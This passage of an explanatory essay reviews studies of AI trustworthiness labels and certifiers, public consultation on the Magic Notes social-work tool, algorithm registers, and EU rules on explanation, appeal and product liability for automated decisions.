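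de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, used a better design, in which some people saw a label and others did not. In the first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company whose software, MyJob, decided who got an interview. The third added university admissions and two low-stakes uses, music and television recommendations. The table gives the rise in each rating, in points on a seven-point scale.

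| Experiment | Participants | Trust in the system's competence | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128, recruited through social media and messages | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Second, simple label | 232 in all, recruited the same way | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| Second, label listing seven principles | | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| Third, label listing seven principles | 846, chosen to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity | 0.79 | 0.64 |

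The first two groups were convenience samples, mostly young and living in Germany, so the third experiment is the best guide. In that experiment, the label still had a large effect on trust in competence, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The label worked about equally well for high and low stakes.

In the third experiment, participants also rated a second system, which had no label. Those who saw a label on the other system rated this one's competence at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among those who saw no label. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 against 3.32. A label could therefore hurt competitors that have never had an audit. But participants read that the second system "has not received a certification label", which few companies would advertise. Half of them also saw the systems in reverse order, and the paper does not make clear whether everyone saw the label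 first.

Neither team observed anyone using a real system. Stated intentions also mean little in hiring, where the employer chooses the software and the applicant can only accept it or not apply.

Not every experiment has found an effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change trust in AI, although trust rose among people who trusted the issuing institution. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes one explanation, that a label matters most when a system already seems moderately trustworthy and less when it seems very trustworthy or very untrustworthy.

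### Graded labels

A certificate is either present or absent, so a tool that failed its audit looks the same as one that nobody audited. Graded labels avoid this problem. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German-speaking adults pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some had a traffic-light label rating their trustworthiness as low (red), intermediate (yellow) or high (green). Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose with the rating, while advertising slogans made no difference to trust or acceptance.

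Participants gave products with no label a middling amount of trust, about the same as products with a yellow light, even though they had no information about the unlabelled products. Pfeuffer (2025) had found the same pattern in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, which tested labels covering only data security and privacy on 102 people. In that study, labels in words produced more trust than coloured ones, but people would pay more for products with coloured labels.

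A hiring tool carries higher stakes than a fridge, and a single colour would suit it badly. The traffic light in the 2026 study combined seven criteria, so excellent privacy could make up for poor fairness. Separate grades would prevent that but make the label more complicated.

### Whom people want as certifier

In Scharowski and colleagues' survey, people said in their own words who should award the label. About 49% named government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. Blösser and Weihrauch (2024) tested this preference in *A consumer perspective of AI certification* with 404 people in Britain, a country they chose partly because trust in government is low there. Each participant considered one type of certifier and rated from 1 to 7 how far they would approve of it certifying eight uses of AI, such as allocating social housing or reading medical images.

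| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

Government scored significantly higher than the two commercial options but not significantly higher than the non-governmental organisation. Its lead was clear in health and safety, but not in finance or social services. The result is consistent with Gallup's finding that Americans prefer independent experts to government, because Blösser and Weihrauch did not offer independent experts as a choice.

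The scores at the bottom of the table are more worrying, because people approved of a company certifying itself about as much as a commercial outsider doing it, even though they had read a description of the process. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people may not have understood the difference. If so, a label has to state plainly who checked the system.

### A label works whether or not it is true

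Pfeuffer assigned the traffic lights at random. The fridges were fictional and nobody had assessed them, but a green light still raised trust. MyJob had not passed an audit either. These experiments show that people respond to labels, but a company with a worthless certificate could expect the same response. The extra trust is warranted only if the tools with labels are better than those without.

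Suppose 700 of 1,000 hiring tools are good, and all 1,000 apply for a label.

| Certifier | Good tools passed | Bad tools passed | Share of labelled tools that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 630 of 700 | 30 of 300 | 95% |
| Lax | 665 of 700 | 270 of 300 | 71% |

The lax certifier's label adds almost no information, since 70% of the tools were good before certification. An applicant who sees only the logo cannot tell which certifier awarded it or on what terms.

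The meaning of a missing label depends on how many companies apply for one. If every tool goes to the strict certifier, only 70 of the 340 without a label are good, and people are right to distrust them. But if only 100 typical tools apply, about 68% of those without a label are good, almost the same share as before any were labelled. De Almeida and colleagues found that people trust unlabelled systems less, which would be a mistake as long as labels are rare and voluntary.

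People who use a system repeatedly can learn from experience that its label is misleading. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online study in which 644 people used AI to identify bacterial infestations. Beforehand, they trusted certified systems more than uncertified ones (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant with them. After use, the system's reliability mattered most, and poor performance disappointed people more when the system was certified. Rejected applicants could not learn this way because, unlike recruiters or radiologists, they do not use the system repeatedly.

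Other people therefore have to make sure the label stays accurate, and an expiry date helps. The Swiss label lasts three years, with two audits in that time. Under the EU AI Act, a notified body's certificate for a listed high-risk use lasts at most four years before renewal. Both are long periods for software that changes every month, so a label should also lapse when the system changes significantly.

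The certifier also has to be able to withdraw a label, and the public has to be able to find out when it does. AVPA's *How are providers tested, audited and certified?* describes such a system for online age checks, in which certificates need periodic renewal, certifiers investigate complaints and can withdraw a certificate, and a public register lists the companies that hold one. AVPA is the industry's trade body, so its description of the rules is not evidence that certifiers enforce them. The register would be more useful if it also kept failures and withdrawals, because deleting an entry makes a failed product look like an untested one.

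Finally, companies must lose more than they gain by misusing a mark. EU consumer law already bans them from displaying a quality mark without authorisation. Even so, Scharowski and colleagues note that some products do not meet EU requirements despite carrying the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that they do. High-risk AI will have to carry the same mark. On most hiring tools, it will mean only that the provider assessed its own product, but applicants could easily mistake it for evidence of an outside check.

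### Examining the tool first

A British project gave people time with a tool before asking for their opinion. Magic Notes, made by the social enterprise Beam, transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* describes Beam's public consultation with the research foundation, which involved 137 people in 18 workshops of about three and a half hours each.

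Only 13% of participants were satisfied with how social care works now. After discussion, 74% thought the benefits of the AI tool Magic Notes outweighed the risks, according to Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025). Care England's *AI in social care* adds that 83% of the public and 75% of people who use social care liked the idea of social workers having the tool, and that participants trusted AI more as they learned about it. Nesta recommended further steps to build confidence, including consent procedures and ways for staff to report problems.

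These opinions are more informative than reactions to a logo because the tool exists and people had hours to ask about it. But a workshop can't establish how often the software gets a summary wrong. In Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, one social worker said the tool at least halved the time an assessment took, though she had to correct its output. Participants could judge whether that trade-off was acceptable only if someone had measured the errors. What they learned also depended on who explained the tool, and its maker was a partner in the project.

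The consultation also came late. Social Enterprise UK's *Public backs use of Beam’s AI tool in social care* reports that 65,000 practitioners in more than 200 organisations were using Magic Notes, so the public could more easily influence how they used it than whether they used it.

Most people whose meetings the tool records did not attend a workshop. Nesta condensed the workshop findings into a label for public sector leaders, so everyone else is again relying on a summary. They may still find the 137 members of the public who took part more credible than the company, much as people accept the verdict of a jury they did not sit on.

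### Public registers

A register lists the algorithms an organisation uses, with their purpose, data and safeguards. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and the Dutch government followed with a national one. Britain has a standard form for public bodies. Central government departments must complete it for tools that significantly affect decisions or deal directly with the public. Compliance began slowly. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, though departments have added more since.

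Good evidence on who reads these registers is scarce. Before Britain designed its form, the research company BritainThinks discussed it with 36 members of the public over three weeks for *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021). Participants wanted the information to be public mainly so that experts and journalists could examine it. For uses such as recruitment and policing, they wanted to be told directly. The British form therefore has a short, plain section and a longer technical one.

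A register can protect people who never read it, provided that somebody else reads it carefully. But in 2025, Amsterdam's entry for its welfare fraud model still contained claims that the city's own pilot had disproved in 2023, so either nobody had spotted the error or nobody had acted on it. An organisation could reduce the risk of such errors by naming a person responsible for each entry and publishing test results beside the claims.

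The EU AI Act will create a public database of high-risk systems in the areas it lists. Entries on policing, migration and border control will be in a restricted section, and critical infrastructure will be registered nationally. Providers must register their systems, and public authorities must register their use of them. Private employers do not have to, so an applicant will be able to look up a hiring tool but not find out from the database which companies use it.

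### Notice, explanation and appeal

She will learn that more directly if the employer follows the Act's rule that deployers of systems in the listed areas must tell people when AI makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can also ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties also start in December 2027 at the earliest. The Act lets people complain to a national authority, but it gives them no right to a new decision.

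The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people the right to challenge some automated decisions. If software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the organisation must generally let the person affected give her side, contest the decision and have a human review it. It must also give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

The word "alone" could exempt many employers, since a recruiter usually gives the final approval. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A second case involved an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled in 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could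 understand, of which data the agency that ran the check had used and how, and that a formula would not be enough. If the agency claimed that an answer would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator would have to weigh its interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

An explanation is most useful when it gives her something to dispute. If she is told that the software counted her two years of medical leave as unemployment, and not just that her score was 41, she has something specific to challenge. That explanation might also reveal a fault that affects other people.

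### Compensation

New EU rules on product liability cover products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. They state explicitly that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. That is still hard when the product is a complex model, so the rules help her in several ways:

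- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if it refuses.
- The court will also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal role once she shows that it is likely.
- The manufacturer remains liable for defects that come from updates under its control, or from failing to supply a security update.

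These rules also make audits useful in lawsuits. A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis could ask for the system's test results, and a company that had hidden a bad result would have to produce it or risk losing the case. But a missed diagnosis does not prove that the system is defective, since even a good system misses some cases.

The rules cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data files. They do not cover discrimination or lost earnings on their own, so a rejected applicant cannot use them. She would have to sue under discrimination law or claim damages for a breach of the GDPR. In a discrimination case, once she has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. The impact ratios in a bias audit could supply those facts, if she can get hold of them. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew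 a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault.

### Whether an appeal makes a decision seem fair

People find decisions fairer when they can contest them. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge invented loan decisions that varied in whether the applicant got an explanation, human oversight or a chance to contest the result. The chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. Surprisingly, human oversight had no detectable effect, though many people ask for it in polls. Applicants may care more about having someone listen to them than about having a person involved somewhere in the process. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues found that people preferred reviews that were done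 by a human, gave a quick result and let them take part.

An appeal, like a label, can mislead. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) ran an experiment in which an experimenter set each of 179 students a target for a task. Some students could give their views before the target was set, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke afterwards thought the procedure was fairer than those who never spoke did, but less fair than those who spoke beforehand did. An employer could therefore gain goodwill from an appeals process that never overturns a decision.

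The employer could show that its appeals process is real by publishing how many people appealed, how long they waited and how many decisions it reversed. Even a real process corrects few errors by itself. If software wrongly rejects 200 applicants, 5% of them appeal and reviewers correct half of those cases, 195 people remain wrongly rejected. The employer can do much more by treating each successful appeal as a sign of a wider fault. If it reverses one rejection because the software penalised a career gap, it should look again at everyone else with a gap.
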